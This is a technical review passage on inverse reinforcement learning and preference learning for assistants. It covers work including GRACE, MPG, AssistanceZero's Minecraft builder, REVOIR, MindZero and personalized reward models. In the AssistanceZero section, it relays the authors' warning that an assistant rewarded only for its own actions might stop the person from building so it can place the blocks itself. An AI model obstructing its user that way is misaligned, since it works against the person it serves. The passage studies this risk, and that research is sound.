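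The output is a point estimate, the posterior mean, so there are no probabilities to calibrate. If no more evidence is coming, acting on it would still earn −4 in the coffee example, compared with −4.9 for acting on one reward drawn from a perfectly calibrated posterior.

### Reward functions written as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, replace the reward network with a short program. A language model reads some demonstrations and writes several reward functions in Python. The search then repeats these steps:

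1. Score each function by how well it separates expert states from other states, using the same kind of discriminator as adversarial IRL.
2. Pick some of the better functions and show the language model their code, along with states that they scored wrongly.
3. Ask the model for improved versions, and keep the best of the old and new functions.
4. After several rounds, train an agent on the best function, and add the states it visits to the examples of non-expert behaviour.

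The last step helps catch reward functions that an agent can exploit. People can also check the code for mistakes, which is much harder with a neural network.

On four simulated bodies, policies trained on GRACE's rewards earned 77% to 98% as much as policies trained on the true reward. These results used code from GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Finding a reward took about 2,000 language model calls per task. GRACE did clearly better than GAIL, an established adversarial imitation method, when GAIL had 10 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, both GAIL and adversarial IRL did better than GRACE on the humanoid body.

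GRACE's prior comes partly from the large amount of code and text its language model was trained on before being given any demonstrations. This helps when the reward resembles something in that material, but it is hard to tell which rewards the model assigns high probability. Sapora and colleagues included three new levels in a set of 20 maze tasks to reduce the chance that the answers were already in the training data. When GRACE works on several tasks, it also builds a library of functions that later rewards can reuse, so some of the prior comes from earlier tasks.

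The search keeps many candidate rewards but returns only the fittest. The fitness scores guide the search and include no explicit prior, so they aren't posterior probabilities. Disagreement among the surviving candidates might still be a useful sign that the demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

### Practising only in the new task

Liu and Zhang designed their method, MPG, to avoid meta-IRL's need for access to the earlier environments. Its reward has two parts:

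R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d(s, a), is the probability that an action fits a given demonstration. During training, actions from the same task count as positive examples, while actions from other tasks and from the robot's current policy count as negative ones. This part carries over what the earlier tasks have in common.

The second part rewards the robot for reducing p(s), its estimated distance from a state like those in the demonstrations, counting each step as 0.001. To learn this estimate, MPG sets p to zero in the demonstrated states and makes it as large as possible elsewhere, without letting it fall by more than 0.001 in one step. This makes the estimate match the length of the shortest known route to a demonstrated state. With λ at 100, each step towards a demonstrated state earns 0.1. A robot that drops a block therefore gets guidance on how to recover, even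 if no demonstrator dropped one.

Like the terms that PEMIRL keeps separate, these rewards cancel along a path, so they don't favour one route over another between the same endpoints. In the five environments where Liu and Zhang tested the two parts separately, neither did as well as the combination.

MPG had an average success rate of 81.2% when given between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each new task. Success ranged from 57.6% for locking a door to 97.0% for opening one. The best competing method for each task was 24.7 percentage points lower on average. In block stacking, increasing the number of earlier tasks from two to four improved the results, but increasing it from four to eight made little difference.

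PEMIRL, the meta-IRL method that averaged only 11.0% in this comparison, had another disadvantage besides the fixed training budget. The other methods started with a policy already trained to copy demonstrations, but Liu and Zhang couldn't pretrain PEMIRL's policy this way because it needs a value of m.

However, MPG lacks the main advantage that PEMIRL showed in the maze. MPG's reward changes along with the policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang say that it can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch. MPG also doesn't keep a distribution over rewards, so a robot using it that has seen someone walk along the wall past a rug has no estimate of how likely it is that they were avoiding the rug.

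## Experiments with assistants that are never told the reward

MandRIL and PEMIRL receive a complete demonstration before they act. An assistant that works alongside someone can't wait for one, because the task would already be finished. It has to start from what people usually want and adjust as it watches the person work. Researchers have trained assistants to do this in simulation, changing the reward between episodes, and have tested some of them with people.

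### Two agents, one of which knows the target

*Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) puts two agents in a row of five squares. Objects of two kinds appear alternately at the two ends. In each episode, one kind is worth 1 point and the other −1, and both agents receive the same reward. One agent, the *principal*, can see which kind is good. The other, the *assistant*, sees only the objects and where the principal is. Each step the principal takes subtracts 0.1 points.

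The two agents learn together by trial and error over many episodes. Their networks' weights don't change within an episode, so the assistant has to store what it infers about the current reward in the memory of a recurrent network.

A principal trained to work alone made 29.5 moves per episode and earned 5.99 points, out of a possible 10 on average. With an assistant it made only 4.0 moves, and the pair earned 9.29. The principal picked up the first object if it was good and stood still if it was bad, and in both cases the assistant then collected the good objects that followed. The principal even left good objects next to it and waited for the assistant to cross the row, because its own steps reduced the score.

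Standing still is informative only to an assistant that knows how the principal behaves. This game has only two possible rewards, so a prior over them can't contain much information. From earlier episodes, the assistant mainly learns what the principal tends to do under each reward, which is the likelihood.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) used a larger game in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, with ten objects on a 5 × 5 grid and ten time steps per episode. They trained ten pairs of agents, each for 15 million episodes, and tested them on 100 tasks not used in training. In one version the principal moved without penalty, and in another each of its moves reduced the reward by 0.4 points. The table gives the average reward and how much of it came from each agent.

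| | Free moves: total | Principal | Assistant | Costly moves: total | Principal | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| Trained pair | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Pair whose assistant has no memory | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Pair whose assistant is told the target | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The trained pair scored only 0.3 or 0.4 points lower when the assistant did not know the target. When moves were penalized, the principal moved just enough to reveal the target and left the rest to the assistant. The 100 test tasks had new arrangements of the same two kinds of objects used in training, so the assistant never had to infer a new reward.

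In other versions of the game, the assistant looked for information. When the agents could see only adjacent squares, the assistant first moved with the principal. Once the principal's actions had revealed the target, the assistant went off to collect that kind of object by itself.

In another version, with a single object in an L-shaped corridor, the assistant learned to do something like asking a question. It could see the target in half of the tasks, which made the principal less inclined to volunteer the information. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting. Nobody had programmed this exchange, but all eight possible tasks appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents could ask about anything new.

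Ten people unfamiliar with the research then took the principal's place in a version where the agents saw images of lemons and plums. Each played 20 games with one of the trained assistants and 20 alone. They averaged 3.8 alone and 4.2 with the assistant, while two trained agents scored 4.6 together. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games the average was 4.7, which implies that the pairs scored only about 0.5 in them, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise. That is far below the 3.8 people averaged alone, so a wrong inference was much worse than no help.

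Woodward and colleagues blame these errors on co-adaptation, in which the assistant learns the habits of one partner. In the version with restricted views, for example, each pair tended to start every episode in the same direction, but that direction varied from pair to pair. They suggest training each assistant with many partners.

### An unknown house

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues increased the number of possible rewards from two to more than 10^400. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of *Minecraft*, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations that can each hold air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the plan, which appears as a transparent overlay. Both can move, place blocks and break them.

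At the start of each training episode, the program picks a house at random from a collection that people built for an earlier project. The reward is

r = d(s) − d(s′)

where d is the smallest number of blocks that someone would still have to place or break to finish the house, s is the state before the two players act and s′ is the state afterwards. Each correct action earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which doesn't fit its own description of the points.)

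No program can keep a probability for each of 10^400 possible houses. The assistant's neural network instead estimates, for each location, how likely each kind of block is to belong there. This takes 11,000 numbers, but it leaves out how the locations are related. If the roof is equally likely to be all wood or all stone, the network gives every roof location a 50% chance of wood, without recording that the locations must match. The omission doesn't affect the estimated reward of an action, because the reward is a sum over locations. When the person lays the first wooden roof block, the network can raise the probability of wood for the whole roof at once.

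Placing a block that is right with probability p is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the assistant should place it only when p is above one half. Many houses share the same basic structure, so p can be high for a wall or foundation after only a few actions by the person. For decorations, p usually stays low until the person starts on them, so the assistant does better to wait.

### Planning with predicted rewards and actions

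The assistant chooses its actions in much the same way as AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any person. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible continuations and picks the action that led to the best ones. The search needs to know what will happen after each action and how much reward it will bring. In the building game, both depend on a house that the assistant can't see, so the network predicts them:

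1. The search picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has not tried much.
2. It draws the person's action at random from the network's prediction of what they will do.
3. It works out the new state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation. There it uses the network's estimate of all later reward, and then updates its estimates for the actions that led there.

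The estimated reward in the third step is

R̂(h, a_H, a_R) = Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ is the house. The belief p depends on h′, which includes the simulated person's action, so the search can account for the fact that the person's next few actions will reveal more of the house, as in the POMDP for an agent with an uncertain reward.

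From short stretches of simulated play, the network learns to choose the actions that the search preferred and to predict the later reward, the person's actions and the house. The training program compares the predicted house with the true one, which the assistant never sees while it is building. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing this penalty reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory reduced it to about zero.

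### Results with simulated builders

The first full test used 1,000 episodes with houses that were not in the training set. A program trained to imitate people's actions played the role of the person. The comparison included PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to act without a separate planning step.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
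|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person took a fifth fewer actions, and the pair completed more of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn both to predict the house and to act on the prediction from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most blocks the assistant places or breaks are wrong, so PPO soon learns to do almost nothing. The best version of PPO received reward only for the assistant's own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

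Better prediction alone didn't solve the problem. Training the best version of PPO to also predict the house reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. The improvement came from the search, which was needed only during training. With the search switched off in the test, the trained network still built 27.3% of the house.

The assistant also needs a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people, with an experienced player as the assistant in half the sessions, and compared eight models. Models trained only to earn reward finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people, but predicted people's next actions poorly. The best imitation model predicted people's actions well but finished only 41%, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with tree search predicted actions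 nearly as well and finished 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-only models performed worst across the different simulated people, as one would expect if they had misjudged how people act.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model for the remaining experiments and compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. They trained the first on 10,000 simulated episodes to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, like an autocomplete program. For the second, they trained a copy of the first further on the recordings of the experienced player. The simulated person took 245 actions alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the further-trained one and 179 with AssistanceZero.

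All three assistants learned from the same collection of houses, so all could learn what houses usually look like. The autocomplete assistant learned something about houses but not how to help someone build one. The comparison is a little unfair to the assistant with further training, though, because that training used only nine recorded sessions.

### Sixteen people and four ways of building

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each participant had a different house from the test set and built it five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions: alone, with the further-trained imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player. The order of the conditions varied between participants so that learning the house would not favour any one of them. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, and none of the assistants,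 including the human expert, had seen the houses.

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. With 16 people, the margins of error were about 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the order of the three is fairly clear. The result with people is more convincing than the one with simulated builders, because the assistant had learned what to expect of builders from a program based on only five people.

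The videos accompanying *AssistanceZero* show how the prior affects the assistant's behaviour. In one, the person marks the outline of the foundation and the assistant digs out the inside, which requires little knowledge of the rest of the house. In another, the person starts a roof, then works on something else while the assistant continues the roof.

In a third video, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps to break the others. Bayes' rule shows why one correction can be enough. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the higher wall is right. Suppose also that someone who wants the higher wall would break a block at the top only 1% of the time, by accident, while someone who wants the lower one would do so 20% of the time. After seeing the person break one block, the assistant should be about 90% sure that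 the wall is too high. Breaking each of the other extra blocks is then worth about 0.8 points.

Participants mentioned this ability to learn from corrections in their comments, so it wasn't limited to one video, but the study didn't measure how often it happened. The game also makes corrections easy, because the person can break a block at any time and the assistant has many steps left to respond. In the block game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, nobody can take a block back.

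### What the building game leaves out

The training and test houses come from the same collection, so the assumption that old and new tasks come from one population is guaranteed to hold. The figure of 10^400 is the number of houses the game allows, but training used only houses that people had built. Nobody in the study wanted something very different from those houses, such as a bridge or a house with its roof on the ground, so the experiments can't show how many corrections the assistant would need if its prior were badly wrong.

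The experiments also didn't compare the learned prior with an uninformative one, but it's fairly clear that the learned prior would do better in this game. If every kind of block were equally likely at every location, regardless of the neighboring blocks, the assistant could learn nothing from the person's actions about the locations the person hadn't reached. Any block it placed there would have a 10% chance of being right and would lose 0.8 points on average. The assistant could build a quarter of the house only because real houses have a common structure.

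Corrected mistakes also have little effect on the reward. Placing a wrong block loses 1 point, and breaking it earns the point back, whether the assistant or the person does it, so only time is lost. The reward doesn't include the person's effort or annoyance if they have to remove ten wrong blocks that the assistant placed. It also can't represent a person's preference for building the roof themselves. An assistant trained this way has learned when a guess is worth making if it can undo the result. This doesn't prepare it for situations where mistakes can't be undone, such as breaking a vase.

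AssistanceZero trains against a fixed model of the person, but people may change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives algorithms for the case where both sides learn. They eventually achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint plan. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game. Halving the remaining shortfall per round from the 63% level can take about 16 times as many rounds, so progress can be slow. These are worst-case guarantees, and the house-building task may well be easier.

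### Language models that guess or ask

The *Minecraft* assistant could not ask the person anything. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by treating each message as an action and each description of a task as a possible reward. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that a fixed list of goals doesn't suit conversation, because people revise their goals as they talk. Their method uses a language model to extract possible goals from the conversation and rank them.

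*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question before acting. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers and estimates how much a question would improve the result. REVOIR asks only if the expected value after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting at once.

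That value can include the user's later corrections. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A correct response is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If the conversation ends with the assistant's response, guessing is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong guess, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96, so the assistant should guess. In an experiment with ambiguous questions, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, even when a question would have helped.

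Another experiment measured how much it helps an assistant to know earlier users' preferences. The assistant had to cook in a simulated kitchen for new users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences without examples of other users' preferences and 56.0% with them in its prompt. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The examples work as a learned prior written in plain text, and they raised REVOIR's score without further training.

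Language models simulated the users in both experiments. In the first, human judges agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real users is an important next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss the value of a question that is useful only together with another.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, directly train a model to choose between guessing, answering several interpretations at once, and asking a question. They also use a simulated user. They tell the model the penalty for a question and for each word, and reward it for accuracy minus these penalties.

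### One hypothesis or several

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, tested directly whether an assistant benefits from keeping several possible goals in mind. Their assistant is a small language model that watches someone do household tasks in a simulated apartment. At each step it lists possible goals m_i, such as setting the table for two, with a probability q_i for each. A separate program then uses these probabilities to plan how to help. Training rewards the model for

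Σ q_i log[P(a | m_i) P(m_i)] − Σ q_i log q_i

where a is the person's actions so far. The first term favours goals that are plausible and explain the actions. The second, called an *entropy bonus*, favours spreading probability over several goals. If two goals explain the actions equally well, splitting the probability evenly scores 0.69 more than choosing one. If one goal is nine times as probable as the other, the best split is 90% and 10%, as Bayes' rule requires.

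The prior P(m_i) comes from a language model that scores whether a goal makes sense in a household. For example, putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a low score. Without a prior, the assistant could explain almost any action by proposing a goal that involves every object in the apartment.

The table shows how much faster people's simulated stand-ins finished their tasks with each version of the assistant.

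| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 19.1% |
| No explicit prior | 17.0% |
| Only one goal at a time | 10.3% |
| No entropy bonus | 5.2% |
| Same language model without this training | 2.3% |

Keeping several possible goals instead of one nearly doubled the speedup, presumably because an assistant with a single guess often started towards the wrong goal. The explicit prior mattered much less, perhaps because the language model already tended to propose sensible goals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result without the entropy bonus to overconfidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single-goal version is fully committed to its guess and still did better.

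Another experiment tested the assistant with 12 people from Johns Hopkins University, who each completed four tasks in the simulated apartment. The assistant made them 19.7% faster than they were alone, while the untrained model made them 2.6% faster. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, made them 23.4% faster. The difference between 19.7% and 23.4% was not statistically significant, but 12 people are too few to show that the two assistants are equally good.

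*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that does not infer the programmer's goal. The assistant continues a program only as far as the text is predictable to another language model, and leaves the less predictable decisions to the programmer. It still relies on a prior about what people write, although it never represents a reward. The autocomplete assistant in *Minecraft* also acted only when it was confident about the person's next action, and saved them 5 actions out of 245.

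## Experiments on people's stated preferences

The assistants that helped people build houses learned what those people wanted by watching them work, but asking is often easier. A chatbot can show someone two answers and record which one they pick. People can choose even when they couldn't write a good answer themselves. Developers commonly train chatbots on such choices, usually by fitting a single reward function to everyone's pooled choices. To learn a separate reward for each person, researchers treat each person as a task. The task distribution is then a population of users, the meta-training tasks are earlier users, and the evidence about a new user is a handful of choices.

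### The Bradley-Terry model

Most of this work uses a likelihood from 1952, the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here A ≻ B means the person picks A over B. If someone's reward is 2 for a short answer and 1 for a long one, they pick the short answer with probability e² / (e² + e), which is 73%. This is the maximum-entropy model with two options, so again only the difference between the rewards matters.

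Suppose 80% of users have this reward, and the other 20% have the same numbers reversed. The odds that a new user likes short answers start at 4 to 1. Each time the user picks a long answer, the odds fall by a factor of e (about 2.7), to about 1.5 after one such choice and 0.5 after two.

A developer who pools everyone's choices will find that people pick the short answer 64% of the time. The best single reward function then favours short answers by 0.57 for everyone, so one user in five keeps getting answers they like less.

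### Fewer questions for robots

An early version of this idea used earlier robot tasks instead of earlier users. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, asked for choices between two short clips of a robot moving, and treated a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each step. They used MAML to find a starting point for the reward network from ten earlier tasks, then tried it on six new ones, such as closing a window. PEBBLE, an established method that doesn't use earlier tasks, had needed up to 50,000 answers for some tasks of this kind. With a twentieth as many answers as PEBBLE, the pretrained network solved almost all the new tasks, and on five of the six it eventually matched training on the true reward.

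A program that knew the true reward gave those answers. Hejna and Sadigh also ran smaller tests with people, who can reasonably answer about a hundred questions. PEBBLE never learned to close the window from people's answers, while the pretrained method made much better use of them. People also found the pretrained method's questions easier, because the prior led the robot to touch objects early on and the clips differed more. But some of the questions that should have been most informative showed two clips that looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions.

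The prior hindered the robot when the task was to close a door. A robot can do this by slamming its arm into the door, and PEBBLE made some progress that way, but the pretrained reward favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

They also moved policies from simulation to a physical robot arm. When reaching for a goal it had learned from a program's answers, the arm stopped an average of about 6 cm from it, compared with 11 to 13 cm for PEBBLE.

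### A personal reward made of shared parts

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to users of language models. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling, the reward of user i for answer y to request x is

r_i(x, y) = Σ w_{i,k} φ_k(x, y)

The functions φ_k are *base reward functions* that all users share, and the weights w_{i,k} are specific to user i. Cai and colleagues use only two base functions, because adding more brought no clear improvement. The base functions take as input a numerical summary of the request and answer, produced by an existing reward model that other researchers had trained on general preferences.

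Every user's weights start at the same values, w₀. The inner update takes one gradient step from w₀ on 10% of an earlier user's training choices, and the outer update uses the loss on the other 90% to improve w₀ and the base functions. Only the two weights change for a new user, which limits how much the method can overfit to a few choices.

Suppose one base function measures detail and the other friendliness (the learned functions have no such labels), and w₀ is (0.6, 0.2). A new user picks an answer that scores 1 point lower for detail and 2 points higher for friendliness. The shared weights favour the other answer by 0.2, which gives this user's choice a probability of 45%. If p is that probability and d is the list of score differences, the update is

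w = w₀ + α(1 − p)d

With a step size α of 0.5, the weights become about (0.33, 0.75), and the same choice now has a probability of 76%.

Some users remain hard to predict after this update. Cai and colleagues give these users more influence on the outer update by multiplying each user's loss L by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/γ))

The threshold τ was set so that about half the users in a batch have losses above it, and γ was set to 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. Concentrating instead on the hardest tenth of users lowered overall accuracy and did not help those users.

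### Results on recorded choices

Real people made the choices in both datasets, but none of them used the resulting system. PRISM contains conversations in which people compared answers from language models. Cai and colleagues used data from 1,287 of these people, with about six conversations each. In the Reddit dataset, 40 people each compared thousands of pairs of post summaries. The experiments used half the people for meta-training and treated the other half as new users. On Reddit, each meta-training user supplied 100 or 150 choices, and each new user supplied 50.

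The table shows how often each method predicted new users' other choices. LoRe also combines base reward functions but learns each user's weights separately. SynthesizeMe writes a description of the user from their earlier choices.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 choices | Reddit, 150 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| One Bradley-Terry reward for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
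| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer existing model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

The fifth row gives the fairest comparison, because most of the other methods also used the older model. In that row, the method leads the best alternative by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, and it leads a single reward for everyone by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The improvements that Cai and colleagues mark as statistically significant are in the last row, where part of the lead may come from the newer model.

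Even so, the shared starting point helped. When Cai and colleagues learned each user's weights without it, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising at all. About three conversations are evidently too few to learn even two weights from scratch.

It is less clear how personal the adapted rewards are. Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which changes a weight by roughly the step size in one step, whatever the user chose. The step size was 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on Reddit, so unless the base functions produce very large scores, most of the improvement may come from a better shared reward.

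### People whose preferences are unusual

A prior learned mostly from the majority could pull estimates for everyone else towards the average. In the example with short and long answers, two choices were enough to outweigh an 80% majority. If only 1% of users liked long answers, the odds against a new user being one of them would start at 99 to 1. The user would have to choose long answers five more times than short ones before it became more likely than not that they liked long answers. Because such a user also picks the short answer 27% of the time, this would take about eleven choices on average, which is more than many new users will make.

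Cai and colleagues measured accuracy for the users whom each method served worst. These are the results for new users on PRISM:

| Version | All users | Worst half | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 64.9% | 53.2% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for hard users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 37.2% |
| Without the learned starting point | 63.1% | 51.4% | 36.1% |

For the worst tenth of users, the method was wrong more often than a coin toss, and the extra weight improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the learned starting point helped these users about as much as it helped others, which is some evidence against the objection.

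But these users may not have unusual preferences. If every person had ten test choices and the method were right 65% of the time for all of them, the worst tenth would still average about 37% accuracy by chance alone. People who answer inconsistently would also end up in this group, and no reward function could predict their choices well. Chance matters much less on Reddit, where each person had well over a thousand test choices. Meta Reward Modeling also did better than the other methods for the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy there, but that group had only four people. A more direct test would group people by how far their choices differ from the majority's.

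### A latent variable for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested their method on simulated users in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Five users each ranked five places in a home where a robot could put a bowl, and most ranked the desk first. A single Bradley-Terry reward favoured the desk and did not reflect the other users' preferences. Their method, variational preference learning, recovered the rewards of all five users. It also outperformed the single reward in a version with 100 users.

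Like PEMIRL, the method has an inference network and a reward function that depends on a latent variable, z, but here z describes a user. The inference network turns some of the user's choices into a normal distribution, q(z). Training maximises

E[log P(choices | z)] − β KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term favours values of z that explain the user's choices. The second uses KL divergence to penalise q(z) for moving away from the prior p(z). If the choices reveal little about the user, q(z) should therefore stay wide. In the robot experiments, Poddar and colleagues also learned the prior's mean and spread from the data.

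The method can use the width of q(z) to choose questions. A question on which all users agree gives no information about a new user, so the method searches for a set of questions whose answers should give the most information about z. With these questions, it needed about half as many answers to reach the same performance as with randomly chosen questions.

Rewards learned from different users' choices, like those learned from demonstrations, have no common unit. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others, which is always between 0 and 1. This made it easier to train a single policy for all users, but the unit is again only a convention.

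The tests with language models also used simulated users. In one test, half the users judged answers only by helpfulness and half only by honesty. Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two kinds of user disagreed. With GPT-2, a single reward predicted about 50% of choices, as one would expect, while variational preference learning predicted 75%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 53% and 61%. Variational preference learning remained more accurate than the single reward when a quarter of a new user's answers were flipped at random.

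Results with real people were much weaker. In Cai and colleagues' comparison on PRISM, variational preference learning predicted 64.0% of new users' choices, while a single reward for everyone predicted 64.2%. Real people agree about many answers, and the data still included those answers. People also don't fall neatly into two or four kinds.

The method can represent uncertainty about a user, but not always reliably. In the tests with helpful and honest answers, β was 0, so training did nothing to discourage overconfidence about a user. The robot, like PEMIRL's, acts on a single value drawn from the distribution. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could decline to answer when its uncertainty is too high, but they haven't tested this.

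### Adapting the language model directly

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, do without a separate reward model. They put a user's earlier choices into the prompt, followed by a new question, and train the language model to make the answer that this user prefers more probable than the alternative. The training implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the whole prompt, π(y | x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the original model. Answers that training makes more probable have a positive reward. The model's weights are the same for every new user, and only the choices in the prompt differ. Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

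Singh and colleagues trained the model on more than a million choices by simulated users. For general questions, language models invented 1,500 people, wrote answers from different points of view and chose between the answers on each person's behalf. Many of these people were described too vaguely to have consistent tastes. The same person might prefer a vegan cake in one choice and a steakhouse in another. Adding details to the descriptions reduced the average entropy of repeated choices from 0.64 to 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

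They also generated new data when the simulated users disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned about one user to the next. This is reasonable for training, but it may have removed some of the simulated users for whom a shared prior works worst.

The next table shows how often another language model, playing new simulated users, preferred each version's answers to those of the original model.

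| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's choices in the prompt | 63.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 67.3% |
| Ordinary preference training, not personalised | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO that first writes a description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the true description | 90.9% |

A written description inferred from the choices was thus nearly as useful as the true one. However, ordinary preference training accounted for about two thirds of FSPO's improvement over a 50% win rate, because the better answer for one user was often better for most users. With only four choices in the prompt, FSPO's win rate was 72.1%, no better than without personalisation.

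Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO with 50 real people from several continents. Participants chose between pairs of answers, then compared FSPO's personalised answers to 11 new questions with another model's. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate varied answers 72% of the time. This is good evidence that training on simulated users can produce answers that real people like.

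This result isn't good evidence of how much the personalisation helped, because neither of the other models had ordinary preference training, which by itself achieved a 72% win rate in simulation. A fairer test would include a model with that training, or show people answers personalised for somebody else. The overall win rate also doesn't show whether people with unusual tastes benefited. The questions mostly called for recommendations, such as where to travel, and didn't cover moral and political values, on which people may differ more.

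### When the situation changes what matters

One person can also seem to want different things at different times. They may want a robot arm to stay away from a hot stove but not mind how close it comes to a cold one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the robot shouldn't learn a separate reward for each case, because the person's concern for safety stays the same and the stove's heat only changes how much distance matters. Similarly, the vase robot might do better if it learned that plastic vases matter less, instead of treating homes with plastic vases as a separate kind of task.

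The method learns *calibrated features*, which adjust a measurement according to the situation. For example, the robot might multiply its closeness to the stove by the stove's heat, both measured from 0 to 1. A closeness of 0.8 would count as 0.4 at half heat and as 0 when the stove is off. The reward is a weighted sum of such features, so the robot can reuse them with new weights when the person has a different task in mind.

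The robot isn't given this rule, and learns it by asking a person about one feature at a time, such as distance from the stove. It shows the person two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better. The person can also say there is no difference. The robot fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers to get a calibrated feature, then learns the weights from ordinary preference questions.

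In simulations of an arm carrying a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as methods that learned a shared representation from up to 50 training tasks. After five to ten questions, its predictions were up to 15% more accurate. In some of these tests, however, the experimenters specified which feature depended on the situation, and the method could use all 100 of its earlier questions on that feature. When all three features depended on the situation, its advantage was smaller.

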